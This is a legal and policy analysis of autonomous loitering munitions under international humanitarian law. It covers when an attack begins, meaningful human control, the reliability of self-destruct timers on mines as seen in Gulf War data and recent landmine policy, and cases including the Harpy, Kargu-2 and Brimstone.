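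"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking military as well as humanitarian considerations into account. A commander who did everything feasible to verify the target and still hit civilians has therefore not broken the duty to verify. The lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) recounts in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the delegates who drafted the article rejected an absolute duty to ensure correct identification, which the United Kingdom considered unrealistic.

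Switzerland and Austria wanted these duties to fall only on senior commanders. The British military manual applies them to anyone with discretion over how to carry out an attack, down to a single soldier. A munition's crew could therefore share these duties if it chooses the timer or the search area.

Israel and the United States have not joined the treaty, as a speaker from the Israel Defense Forces, giving a personal view, pointed out at a round table of IIHL (2021), a humanitarian law institute in Sanremo. Their position matters here because both countries make loitering munitions. Customary law still requires both to take precautions, but states disagree about its exact scope and wording.

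### The launch reading and the strike reading

On the launch reading, the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, and that person is legally judged by what they knew and could have foreseen then. On the strike reading, each strike or new target needs its own assessment, which nobody can complete until the weapon has found the target.

The ICRC gives the main argument for the launch reading's timing. The law requires people to make these assessments, and no person chooses the target after activation, so people have to make them beforehand. The CCW's amended protocol on mines provides a precedent, since it applies several rules about attacks from the moment a soldier lays the mine. Jan Maarten Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy* that people program the target parameters of a loitering munition just as they do for a guided one, although only the guided munition's user has to know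 the specific target. Türkiye similarly said in Geneva that control need not be direct in every phase of a weapon's use.

The launch reading has a loose version and a strict one. In the loose version, one activation is one attack, and the commander weighs the whole search once. Ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have declared that attackers should assess military advantage from an attack "as a whole", and the American law of war manual states the same position. These statements give the loose version some support, but they concern only how to measure military advantage. The ICRC replies that the whole must still be a finite event made up of related strikes, such as strikes on several radars that might together disable one air-defence system. Twenty munitions sent against a supply column might count as one attack, but twenty sent to hit whatever trucks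 pass probably would not.

The ICRC takes the strict view. It counts each engagement as a separate attack but treats them all as starting when the weapon is activated, so it wants the user to vet every possible strike beforehand. This is much more demanding than asking whether the operation seemed reasonable overall.

Sari defends the strike reading, arguing that the duty to verify concerns the particular object about to be hit. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that a sensor has detected a rocket launcher and not a lorry. Verification involves gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the object legally, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that passed those checks. A person can decide before launch that hostile radars are lawful targets but cannot confirm the identity of a radar that has not been found yet,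 so in Sari's view a user cannot complete the duty at activation. The same goes for proportionality, because the expected civilian harm depends on where the target is and what surrounds it.

He finds support in court rulings. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal ruled that the military character of a zone could not justify the attacks within it, and required attackers to distinguish civilian from military targets case by case. Danish and Norwegian military manuals require armies to keep reassessing a target until they attack it, even if it is already on an approved list. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a lawful target once the unit has moved elsewhere.

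These are good reasons to think that verification must be specific and current. But the cases concern the shelling of places that people had chosen, and the manuals mostly concern target lists, so they do not settle whether a person must still verify a target that a weapon has found on its own. States' positions also do not always fit one reading. The United Kingdom's manual calls for constant review of targets, but its declaration on joining the treaty says that commanders must decide on the information reasonably available "at the relevant time", without specifying when that is.

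According to the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, its researcher Jonathan Kwik thinks that counting each activation as one attack allows too much autonomous activity, while counting each shot as one could rule these weapons out altogether. He instead groups strikes by how close they are in time and space. In his worked example, this gives five attacks, which matches neither the number of activations nor the number of shots. Article 36 (2015) also accepted that one attack can include several uses of force, but insisted that an attack must have limits in time and space, because more autonomy could otherwise stretch the idea of an attack until it no longer secured human control.

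How to count attacks matters for an automatic gun or a swarm, but hardly at all for a loitering munition that can strike only once. The dispute over that munition is about when somebody has to assess the target.

A deeper disagreement is whether software may perform part of the assessment. The ICRC says that people may not delegate legal judgments to machines. Sari says that people cannot finish verification at launch. Together, these claims imply that a munition may search for its own target only while a person can still check what it finds. The ICRC avoids this conclusion by moving the whole assessment to launch. Sari avoids it by letting the munition perform some of the steps, such as matching a signal against a list. So someone can support the strike reading without agreeing with the campaigners that a person must approve each strike.

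### The convoy at minute 12

Suppose a commander releases a munition for 20 minutes to find and attack military trucks along a 5 km stretch of road. No civilians are on the road at launch. At minute 12 a civilian convoy drives onto it at 30 km/h, and at minute 15 the munition dives on one of the convoy's lorries because its software has misclassified the lorry as a military truck.

At launch the convoy was still 6 km from the road, so a commander who had checked only the 5 km would not have seen it. To rule out any vehicle arriving at that speed within 20 minutes, she would have had to check every road leading in for 10 km.

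The ICRC expects her to account for all reasonably foreseeable changes between launch and strike. If an aid agency had announced the convoy, she should not have launched a weapon that would be active then. If lorries used the road every hour, she had to expect some, even if she knew nothing about this convoy. In a nearly identical case, the ICRC considers it indiscriminate to send an autonomous weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The convoy would be hard to foresee only in unusual circumstances, for example if the road had been closed for weeks and a sudden evacuation reopened it.

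Foresight matters more when the targets are trucks. Sari points out that a Harpy confirms its target by the hostile radar signal, the same feature that defines the category of lawful targets. Image-recognition software uses learned features that only stand in for the legally relevant ones, and a truck's shape is a poor guide to whether it carries ammunition or families.

At minute 12, the operator has three minutes to call the munition off, but only if an observer reports the convoy and the link to the munition works. In that case the duty to cancel applies, even though the road was clear at launch. The Swedish aid organisation Diakonia says parties cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground.

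The duty to cancel an attack fits the launch reading better, because it then applies from launch onwards. If the attack begins only when the munition selects a lorry, the duty covers little more than the dive. This probably makes little difference in practice, since the general duty of constant care would still apply during the search, but it is awkward that a reading meant to protect civilians better would narrow the duty to cancel.

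If the link is down, the observer can see the convoy but nobody can stop the munition, so cancelling is not feasible. But the ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have made feasible. If the commander also had a munition whose operator could watch the road and abort, she may have chosen the wrong one. She has a better defence if jamming would have made the other munition useless.

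The table compares the likely results, using the ICRC's strict version of the launch reading.

| What happened | Launch reading | Strike reading |
|---|---|---|
| The commander knew, or should have known, that civilian lorries would come | Unlawful launch | Unlawful launch |
| Nobody could foresee the convoy; the operator learned of it in time and did nothing | Lawful launch, unlawful failure to cancel | The same |
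| Nobody could foresee the convoy; the link was down and no better weapon was available | Probably no violation | Disputed: the last check fell to the software |

The readings lead to different conclusions only in the last case. On the launch reading, the commander answers for her decision to launch. That decision was reasonable, so nobody broke Article 57, even though civilians died. On the strike reading, nobody had finished verifying the target when she launched, and the munition then made an error in the last step. Only the people who left that step to the software can be blamed. They may include the commander and whoever tested the munition and set how close a match it needed. Whether they broke the law depends on whether the law allows software to complete the verification at all.

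The result is similar if the munition correctly hits a military truck while the convoy is passing it. The target was lawful, and the commander had reason to expect no civilian harm when she launched the munition. By minute 15 the expected harm might have been excessive, but nobody was assessing it. Sari quotes a 2020 book by Amoroso, who thinks that judging proportionality in advance is adequate only for autonomous weapons that cannot loiter and that attack preplanned targets. On that view, the commander could not have adequately judged proportionality for this munition at launch.

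### The same road with a 20-second window

In a 20-second window, the convoy travels about 170 metres, so it cannot affect the strike if it was 6 km away at launch. A munition flying at 100 km/h covers only about 560 metres, so the commander has a much shorter stretch of road to check than she would with a longer window. She can know nearly everything that could affect the strike, and an assessment made at launch rests on almost the same facts as one made at impact.

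The duty to cancel also loses most of its practical effect, because an observer would hardly have time to notice a change, report it and send a command to the munition. Under both readings, the question is then whether the launch decision was sound. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a similar case that is already accepted. A fighter pilot may have only seconds to fire at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers, and computers also guide the missile to its target, but Horowitz and Scharre still consider the missile to be under meaningful human control.

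Some differences remain even when the window is only 20 seconds. If the convoy is already on the road, a short window does not protect it from faulty software. An automatic gun can strike many times in 20 seconds, so people can still disagree about how many attacks took place. The commander has still chosen a type of truck, not a particular one, so software confirms the target, however briefly it searches. But most of the practical disagreement in the convoy case came from what could change during the search, and very little can change in 20 seconds.

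### Tracking and tracing

A commander can comply with the law and still lack control of a strike. Asking whether she was "in the loop" does not help much to determine whether she had control. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to drop the phrase, partly because the answer depends on how much the loop covers. The commander is in the loop if it covers the whole mission, but not if it covers only the weapon's dive. DiNapoli compares her to an American football coach who calls a play but is not part of it, and cites a former NATO secretary general who considers a person who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop.

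The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more useful test in 2018, arguing that meaningful human control requires both "tracking" and "tracing". Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracing means that the outcome leads back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understood what it could do and recognised that others could rightly hold them responsible.

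The convoy is a decisive reason not to strike, but the munition responds only to shapes, so tracking has failed because the convoy's arrival does not change the munition's behaviour. Tracking had arguably failed from the start, since a convoy would not have changed that behaviour at any point in the search. The failure was not apparent for the first 12 minutes because the road was empty.

Whether tracking is satisfied depends on what counts as the system. Suppose soldiers at both ends of the road can see traffic and radio the operator, who can abort. The soldiers, the operator and the munition together respond to the convoy, even though the munition alone does not. This arrangement satisfies tracking only while the link works.

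Tracing can succeed even when tracking fails. If the commander knew that the software confused civilian lorries with military ones and that nobody would be watching, but launched anyway, the deaths can be traced directly to her. If the manufacturer had wrongly assured her that the munition could tell the lorries apart, she did not understand the weapon. The deaths might then be traced to whoever tested or approved it, provided that person understood its limits, but if nobody did, tracing fails too.

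The launch view therefore secures tracing much better than tracking. It identifies a person who must answer for the strike, but that person may have had no way to make the munition respond to the convoy. Horowitz and Scharre's own test has the same emphasis. They require an informed and conscious decision, enough information about the target, weapon and context to ensure that the action is lawful, and a properly tested weapon with trained operators. A commander who cannot predict traffic on the road would lack the necessary information. One who could reasonably expect an empty road would pass, even if no one could respond at minute 12.

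A strict tracking requirement would be too strong, though, because it would also rule out artillery shells, which cannot respond to new reasons in flight. Artillery still counts as controlled, presumably because the flight leaves so little time for new reasons to arise. The same is true of the 20-second munition if the commander has a current view of the road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account explains why the longer window is worse, but not how long a window must be for control to end.

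### What would settle the question

The clearest solution would be for states to agree on when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins, or on which assessments a user may complete before launch. The Geneva drafts have concentrated on which weapons count as autonomous, which does not settle when a commander must finish verifying such a weapon's targets. SIPRI (2023) also found it unclear how to interpret "specific military objective", a key phrase in the ban on indiscriminate attacks, for weapons that act on preprogrammed instructions.

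State practice could also produce a rule if enough states acted consistently because they considered it law. But states differ even on how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest belief held in good faith, and the United Kingdom gives a target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. A munition whose matches were right 60 per cent of the time might meet the Norwegian standard but probably not the French one. Practice with these munitions is also hard to study unless armies disclose what timers they set and what their crews knew.

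A court that heard a case like the convoy would have to take a position. In the appeal of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, judges asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed that the object attacked was making an effective contribution to military action. The commander in the convoy case had no belief about that particular lorry. A court could accept her general belief about lorries on that road, which would favour the launch reading, or hold that a general belief is not enough. But such a case would probably arise only after civilians had died, and other states might not accept the ruling.

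States may find it easier to agree on how long an assessment made at launch stays valid. Sari notes that SIPRI researchers treated this question as open in 2021. Even if states disagreed about when an attack begins, they could require a munition to stop searching once its commander can no longer rely on what she knew at launch. If she can see 1 km beyond each end of the road and traffic moves at 30 km/h, her assessment of the road stays valid for two minutes, not 20.

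## Whether time limits hold in practice: the record of self-destructing mines

A two-minute limit on a munition's search protects people only if the munition does stop. Armies have the most experience with such limits in mines, which they have fitted with timers for decades so that nobody has to stay behind and watch them.

### One hour at sea

Time limits on weapons outside human control date back at least to Hague Convention VIII of 1907, which covers contact mines at sea. It forbids unanchored mines unless they are designed to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Because the hour starts only when control ends, a crew could keep a drifting mine live for as long as they controlled it.

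The rule for anchored mines was less strict. They had to become harmless if they broke loose, and states promised to "do their utmost" to make them harmless "within a limited time", but did not specify how long. Torpedoes had to become harmless once they missed. Only unanchored mines, whose position was hardest to predict, had a fixed time limit.

The convention is poor evidence of whether such limits work. It applied only if every state in a war had joined it, and the study *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that this has never strictly happened, although the convention has influenced customary law. It also covers only mines that explode on contact, not modern mines that detect a ship from a distance.

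### Thirty days, then 120

The main time limits for land mines are in the CCW's Amended Protocol II, the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996). It has been in force since December 1998, and the United Nations lists 106 parties, including the United States.

The strictest rule covers antipersonnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter. Manufacturers must design and build them so that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one activated mine in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

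If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines and all of them activate, the limits allow up to 1,000 to remain after 30 days and up to 10 to still work after 120 days. If the timer fails to destroy 1,000, the backup has to disable at least 990 of them. The limits do not cover mines that fail to activate, which also contain explosive.

Under the protocol, antipersonnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must either meet the same standard or be in an area that soldiers fence, mark and monitor, and clear before they leave. Certain mines that throw fragments in one direction need neither the fence nor the timer for up to 72 hours, if the unit that laid them stays right beside them and the area is monitored to keep civilians out.

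The rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines is much weaker. They need a self-destruct or similar mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible". The protocol sets no number of days, but the mine should stop working when it no longer serves its military purpose. States later tried to agree on stricter rules, but the talks produced no new protocol. A document from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists "active life" among the most controversial issues.

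### What American forces scattered in 1991

The best evidence on how timers perform in war comes from *Military Operations* (2002), a Government Accountability Office study of American mines in the 1991 Gulf War. That war was the largest combat use of the newer scatterable mines.

American forces used three systems. ADAM is an artillery shell that scatters antipersonnel mines, RAAM is a similar shell with antitank mines, and Gator is an aircraft bomb that scatters both kinds. Most American self-destructing mines can be set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. They explode after 80 to 100 per cent of the set time, so a 4-hour mine may go off after 3 hours and 12 minutes. If the timer fails, the battery is supposed to run down within 120 days.

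The services reported using 117,634 of these mines, and more than 99 per cent were Gators. Aircraft dropped them on an airbase in Kuwait and around places where Iraq might have hidden Scud missile launchers. Marines fired 432 ADAM and 432 RAAM mines to strengthen a defensive position.

The Pentagon claimed that 99.99 per cent of self-destructing mines self-destruct as designed, and that the battery backup is even more reliable. It had tested almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground over 14 years, and no live mine remained afterwards. If more than about one mine in 22,000 had stayed live, the testers would probably have found at least one.

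After the war, Kuwait hired an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield. CMS reported finding 1,977 unexploded American scatterable mines there. At the claimed failure rate, there should have been about 12 in the whole war zone.

### Whether the count can be trusted

The Department of Defense told GAO that the company's data were unreliable. For example, CMS reported 746 RAAM mines, but American forces had fired only 432. This is a serious objection. The ADAM figure also looks odd, since CMS reported 185, or 43 per cent of all those fired.

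Even without the artillery mines, 1,046 Gators remain, or 0.9 per cent of all the Gators that the services reported using. That is about 90 times the claimed failure rate, and the count covers only one sector, although aircraft also dropped many Gators in Iraq.

Another possibility is that American forces used more mines than they recorded. The Army complained in a report that the Air Force had flown more than 35 Gator missions without reporting them. But 1,046 failures would match the claimed rate only if aircraft had dropped more than 10 million Gators, and American forces took about 2.2 million mines of all types to the war.

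GAO also noted that the Pentagon supplied no alternative figures. The Pentagon's programme manager for mines had visited the clearance work and considered its records thorough and accurate. Kuwait paid CMS for the area it cleared, not for each item, so the company had no obvious reason to inflate its count. The count probably contains some errors, but an error by a factor of a hundred seems very unlikely.

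### Why tests and the battlefield differ

Part of the gap probably arises because the proving-ground result concerns live mines, whereas a clearance team counts everything that has not exploded. In a test of Volcano, another American system, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way. One was a dangerous dud and 24 were duds that had never armed, so the failure rate was 0.2 per cent counting only dangerous duds and 4.4 per cent counting all duds.

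In Gator tests, 3 per cent of the antitank mines and 5 per cent of the antipersonnel mines that survived landing did not arm. At those rates, about 4,000 of the Gators that the services dropped in 1991 would not have armed. If most of those also failed to self-destruct, they could account for all 1,046 Gators that CMS found, even if the timer worked on every armed mine. The Pentagon's claim and CMS's count could then both be roughly right for Gators. The 931 artillery mines would still need another explanation, but the figures for them are also the most doubtful.

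This would be little comfort to a farmer, who cannot tell whether a mine has armed. Former CMS employees told GAO that they treated the mines as hazardous and believed some Gators had exploded for no apparent reason more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat. In one test, an antitank mine did not explode when triggered, but activated when it was picked up and shaken.

According to Army manuals, these mines are also less reliable on sand, slopes, snow, vegetation and hard surfaces, and between 5 and 15 per cent of scatterable mines come to rest on their edges. In Kuwait, blowing sand buried mines that had landed on the surface. Tests at a proving ground can reproduce some of these conditions, but probably not all of them at once.

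The Army's 1998 field manual gave soldiers a much less optimistic figure than the Pentagon's briefings did. The table applies each rate to the 117,634 mines used in 1991.

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Rate | Number of mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon claim | Mines that fail to self-destruct | 0.01% | 12 |
| CMS, one sector of Kuwait | Unexploded mines found | 1.7% | 1,977 |
| Army field manual | Mines that fail to self-destruct "as intended" | 2–5% | 2,353–5,882 |
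| Amended Protocol II | Activated mines allowed to remain after 30 days | 10% | 11,763 |

The manual's figure may include some mines that explode too early, but it is still at least 200 times the Pentagon's, and the company's count does not look unusual compared with it. The mines of 1991 may have met the 30-day standard that states adopted five years later, because that standard is loose. It is not known whether they met the 120-day standard, because CMS did not separate mines that still worked from those that did not.

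Timers nevertheless made a large difference. Almost all of 118,000 mines without timers would have stayed live until someone cleared them or set them off. With timers, 95 per cent would have self-destructed even at the manual's highest failure rate.

### Who knows when the clock started

A timer is useful to other people only if they know where the mines are and when they will expire. In 1991 they often lacked this information, which was "next to impossible to obtain" and pass on to ground commanders, according to a Pentagon fact sheet. Some American units drove through Gator minefields that nobody had told them about.

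The services attributed none of their casualties to American mines. But 142 casualties came from mines or other explosives that nobody had clearly identified, so GAO could not rule out that American mines had caused some of them. The Pentagon replied that there was no evidence of this. GAO did not study harm to civilians.

Bomb disposal teams do not rely fully on the timers. Their procedure for unexploded Gator mines is to wait 22 days, about one and a half times the longest timer setting, and then normally to blow them up from a distance.

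### Why the Mine Ban Treaty makes no exception for timers

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits all antipersonnel mines, which it defines as mines set off by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". This definition applies however long a mine lasts, even if only four hours, so members may not use the M86. During the negotiations, the United States asked for an exception for the antipersonnel mines in mixed systems such as Gator. The other governments refused, and the United States did not join the treaty.

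The main argument against an exception is that a timer does not affect whom a mine kills while it is live, so a mine set to expire within hours can still kill a child before then. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), from the campaign that pressed for the treaty, calls mines inherently indiscriminate because nobody can aim one at a specific person.

A total ban is also easier to check, because any antipersonnel mine an inspector finds in use is a violation. If the treaty allowed mines with reliable timers, somebody would have to decide which timers were reliable. In Kuwait, the buyer of the mines and the clearance company gave failure rates that differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

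Another of the treaty's aims, preventing long-term harm, gives less support to banning mines with timers. The treaty's preamble, reproduced in the National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, lists harms that continue "for years after emplacement", such as refugees being unable to return home. A mine that reliably expires after four hours causes far less of this harm. Some harm would remain, because villagers who find one unexploded mine may avoid the whole field.

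### Why the cluster munitions treaty gives timers some credit

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small bomblets, but its ban does not cover those that meet five conditions. The weapon must contain fewer than ten submunitions. Each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and attack a single target object, and have both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

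The treaty sets these conditions to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger from unexploded submunitions. A timer addresses only the danger from unexploded submunitions, since it doesn't stop hundreds of bomblets from landing across a town at once. The negotiators therefore also restricted the number of submunitions and required them to detect a target. They had a recent reason not to rely on timers alone, because Israeli bomblets with self-destruct fuzes had left many duds in southern Lebanon in 2006.

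Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell is generally regarded as meeting the conditions. It releases two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles as they descend. These are close to time-limited pursuit munitions that operate for only seconds. States were therefore willing to accept a weapon that finds its own target and then expires, as long as it attacks an object, searches briefly and comes in small numbers. A self-destructing antipersonnel mine also has a timer, but it is set off by people and may wait for days.

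### The military reply

Armies answer that mines reduce the number of soldiers they need. Under American doctrine, forces use mines to protect troops, slow or redirect an attack, and hold ground with fewer people. A timer lets a commander do this for a couple of days without leaving mines that stay dangerous for decades. American forces used only mines with timers in the 1991 Gulf War, although they had more than 200,000 older antipersonnel mines in the region, so the newer mines may have been used in place of more harmful ones.

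Nobody has shown how much the mines used in 1991 achieved. The Pentagon gave GAO no evidence that they had killed enemy soldiers, destroyed equipment or slowed anyone down. They may still have worked, because drivers who take another road to avoid mines leave little to record. The Pentagon also objected, fairly, that one war is a narrow basis for judging how useful mines are. But some American commanders were reluctant to use mines, with or without timers, where their own troops might have to pass.

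### American policy since 2014

In 2014 President Obama limited American use of antipersonnel mines to the Korean Peninsula. The first Trump administration lifted that restriction in 2020, allowing mines with self-destruct timers elsewhere, and President Biden restored it in June 2022.

Two years later, Biden approved sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, although Ukraine had joined the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids its members to acquire them. American officials stressed that these mines would stop working within two weeks. Landmine survivors protested at the treaty's review conference in Cambodia that month (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

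US policy changed again on 2 December 2025, when a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed the Biden policy. According to Common Dreams' *'Devastating': Amnesty Rips Hegseth Memo Reversing Limits on Landmines* (2025), which cites the Washington Post, the memo removes the geographic limits and gives regional commanders the authority to use mines. It also allows stockpiled mines to be destroyed only if they are "inoperable or unsafe". Old mines may therefore stay in service longer, which makes it more important to test their timers as they age.

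### The mines near Shiraz

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, pictures appeared to show American Gator antitank mines in a village near Shiraz. CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz* reports that three weapons experts identified them for the research group Bellingcat. The United States is the only country in that war known to have Gators. CBS could not independently verify the pictures, and the American command responsible for the region declined to comment.

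Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes the campaign's Landmine Monitor 2026, which also states only that American forces "may have used" the mines in or near populated areas. If they did, it was apparently their first use of scatterable antitank mines in a conflict since 1991.

Iranian state media said several people had died and some of the mines had exploded when people handled them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a visitor who, accompanied by Iranian officials, saw four mines and photographed a bloodstain where witnesses said a 31-year-old father had been killed. The pictures showed no antipersonnel mines, so the Mine Ban Treaty would not have prohibited these weapons even if the United States had joined it.

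Nobody outside the American military seems to know how the timers were set, and villagers could not tell whether a mine they found had failed or was still within its set time. If the setting was 4 hours, mines that people found intact days later had failed to self-destruct. If it was 15 days, those mines may have been working as intended, and even a perfect timer would not have protected anyone who picked one up in the first week.

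The timer also added a danger. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS that a mine like this could "spontaneously detonate" near someone who did not know it was there. Amended Protocol II requires armies to record self-destruct times and, where circumstances permit, to warn civilians who may be affected. That warning would help people living among the mines only if it reached them in time.

### Mines return to Europe

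Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). They were the first countries to withdraw, and did so because of the renewed threat from Russia. The treaty still has 162 parties. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

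All five countries remain bound by Amended Protocol II, so its time limits now matter more to them. The protocol will require timers on antipersonnel mines that they scatter from a distance, but it will let them lay mines without timers by hand along a border if soldiers fence and monitor the area.

Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty during the war. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful and says Ukraine has since made and used new antipersonnel mines, including types that drones deliver. Amended Protocol II counts a mine as remotely delivered if it is "dropped from an aircraft". A drone is an aircraft in the ordinary sense, so these mines should also need a self-destruct timer and a backup under the protocol.

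Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 84 per cent of them civilians. This was the highest total since 2020. These figures are weak evidence of how well timers work, because they combine all kinds of mines with unexploded shells and bombs, and many armed groups make their own mines. But they show why even a low timer failure rate matters when countries order mines by the million.

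### What carries over to drones

In one respect, a time limit is much more dependable on a drone than on a mine. A mine uses hardly any energy while it waits, so a failed timer can leave it dangerous for months, or for years if it has no battery to run down. A drone uses energy constantly in flight, and when its power runs out, it usually falls and can no longer look for a target, even if every timer on board has failed.

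The drone may still search for longer than its user intended. If it has fuel for two hours and its 20-minute timer fails, it can keep searching for another 100 minutes. At 20 square kilometres an hour, the rate of the illustrative munition described earlier, it would search about 33 square kilometres in that extra time.

A drone that crashes with its warhead intact poses a separate problem, similar to that of an unexploded bomblet, and an army that launches thousands of drones will probably leave many of them behind. Besides the mines, CMS found almost 118,000 unexploded American bomblets in its sector of Kuwait. Bomblets, unlike mines, were not designed to be set off by their victims, but the services attributed 80 American casualties to unexploded bomblets during the war.

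A drone is much more like a mine if it can land beside a road and keep its sensor on. It uses far less power on the ground than in flight, so it can wait much longer for a target. If its timer fails, it is in effect a mine until the battery runs out.

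## Whether the weapon stays with the target a person meant

Even with a timer that works perfectly, a munition can hit the wrong target before its time runs out. A 20-minute limit preserves little control if the munition spends the last minute diving on something its user never meant to hit.

How easily anyone can check whether a weapon stayed with the intended target depends on how specifically the user chose that target. A photograph of the wreck may show whether a drone hit the particular truck its operator picked. But if a crew sent a munition to attack any radar in a district, a photograph can show at most that it hit a radar. A weapon that searches can therefore have an excellent record of hitting what its users specified, because they specified only a type of target.

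### Weapons that hunt radars

The user of a Harpy chooses only a type of signal and an area. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also attacks air-defence radars. The HARM detonates about 4.5 minutes after launch and has a range of roughly 90 km, while the Harpy can search for 2.5 hours and travel more than 480 km.

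Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, explain that if a crew switches off its radar, the Harpy automatically breaks off its attack and goes back to circling. It may then find and attack a different transmitter without anyone deciding on the change. This is normal operation for a Harpy, since both transmitters match what the user asked for, but it would be a serious fault in a drone following one chosen truck. The Harpy also has no camera, so it cannot detect people standing beside the radar.

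Its successor, the Harop, can also home in on radars, but it carries daylight and infrared cameras. An operator directs it to an area, picks a target from the video and orders the attack. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, therefore calls it a "human-in-the-loop" system, although some analysts describe it as homing in on radars autonomously. Bode and Watts suggest both descriptions may be right, because the Harop may be able to strike without a person's assessment, while its users currently keep an operator involved. It is unclear whether any army has used the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

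Azerbaijan's use of the Harop against Armenian forces in 2020 shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish whether a weapon hit the target a person meant. Azerbaijan reportedly turned old Antonov An-2 biplanes into remotely piloted decoys and flew them towards Armenian air defences. When Armenian crews tracked the biplanes by radar, Harops picked up the signals and dived. Video posted online appears to show a Harop destroying a radar that October. Such a video can confirm that the munition hit a military radar, but not whether an operator looked at the radar first.

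### What the UN panel wrote about Libya

The Kargu-2, a 7 kg Turkish quadcopter that can fly for 30 minutes, is often cited as the first weapon to have hunted people by itself, based on one paragraph in a 548-page report.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described an offensive by forces allied with the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord against the forces of commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It said these systems were programmed so that they could attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

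The wording establishes less than many news stories suggested. Because of the "or", the paragraph does not attribute any particular attack to a Kargu-2. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do, and a munition can attack without a data link even after an operator has picked its target. The word "find" suggests a search, but the panel did not say that any Kargu-2 had carried one out.

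The panel also did not specify whether a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. Brookings' article links "significant casualties" to the attack on the convoy, but in the panel's text that phrase refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. The date of the attack is uncertain too. The panel wrote only that the attacks on convoys came after the Libyan prime minister announced the offensive on 27 March 2020. Its table of arms transfers lists the Kargu-2 as identified on 27 May and a Harpy, whose supplier it does not name, as identified on 6 April.

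STM, the Turkish company that makes the Kargu-2, denied that the drone could choose and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. But before the panel's report came out, STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", and a 2018 promotional video appeared to show the drone identifying a parked pickup truck and striking it. In later brochures, STM describes autonomous navigation, with the strike left to the operator. Bode and Watts think the company most probably changed how it described the drone rather than the drone itself.

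The Kargu-2 may therefore have been able to search for targets without a data link to an operator in 2020, but there is no good public evidence that it did so in Libya, and no public evidence at all about whether it hit the intended targets.

### Why Britain changed the Brimstone

Britain's experience with the Brimstone missile is better documented. The original version used only radar and found its own targets after launch. Its designers expected it to attack massed tanks, but by 2008 British aircraft were supporting troops against insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan.

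In June that year the head of the Royal Air Force, Sir Glenn Torpy, confirmed that the missile would get a second seeker. FlightGlobal reported that the missile's radar and its fire-and-forget use had challenged military planners since it entered service. The new seeker would let someone mark an object with a laser, and the missile would follow the reflected light. This "man-in-the-loop" function was meant to reduce targeting errors and collateral damage.

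Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* reports that the rules of engagement required a person to watch the attack until impact, because a bus full of schoolchildren looks much the same on the radar as a pickup full of insurgents.

This seems to conflict with reports that the Brimstone can reject buses and cars, but both may be true. The software only has to distinguish buses from tanks when the missile is looking for tanks, but it has to distinguish one light vehicle from another when the enemy drives pickups. Even a perfect match for "pickup" would not show who was inside. The target profile that had worked against one kind of enemy therefore became nearly useless against the next.

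The official explanations were vaguer. Torpy spoke of more capability against current targets, and the Ministry of Defence spoke of making weapons suit their environment. The evidence that concern about civilians prompted the change therefore comes from the trade press, but the two accounts agree, and the change is not in doubt. According to CSIS, the RAF had 300 missiles converted under an urgent 2007 requirement, and the new version entered service in 2008.

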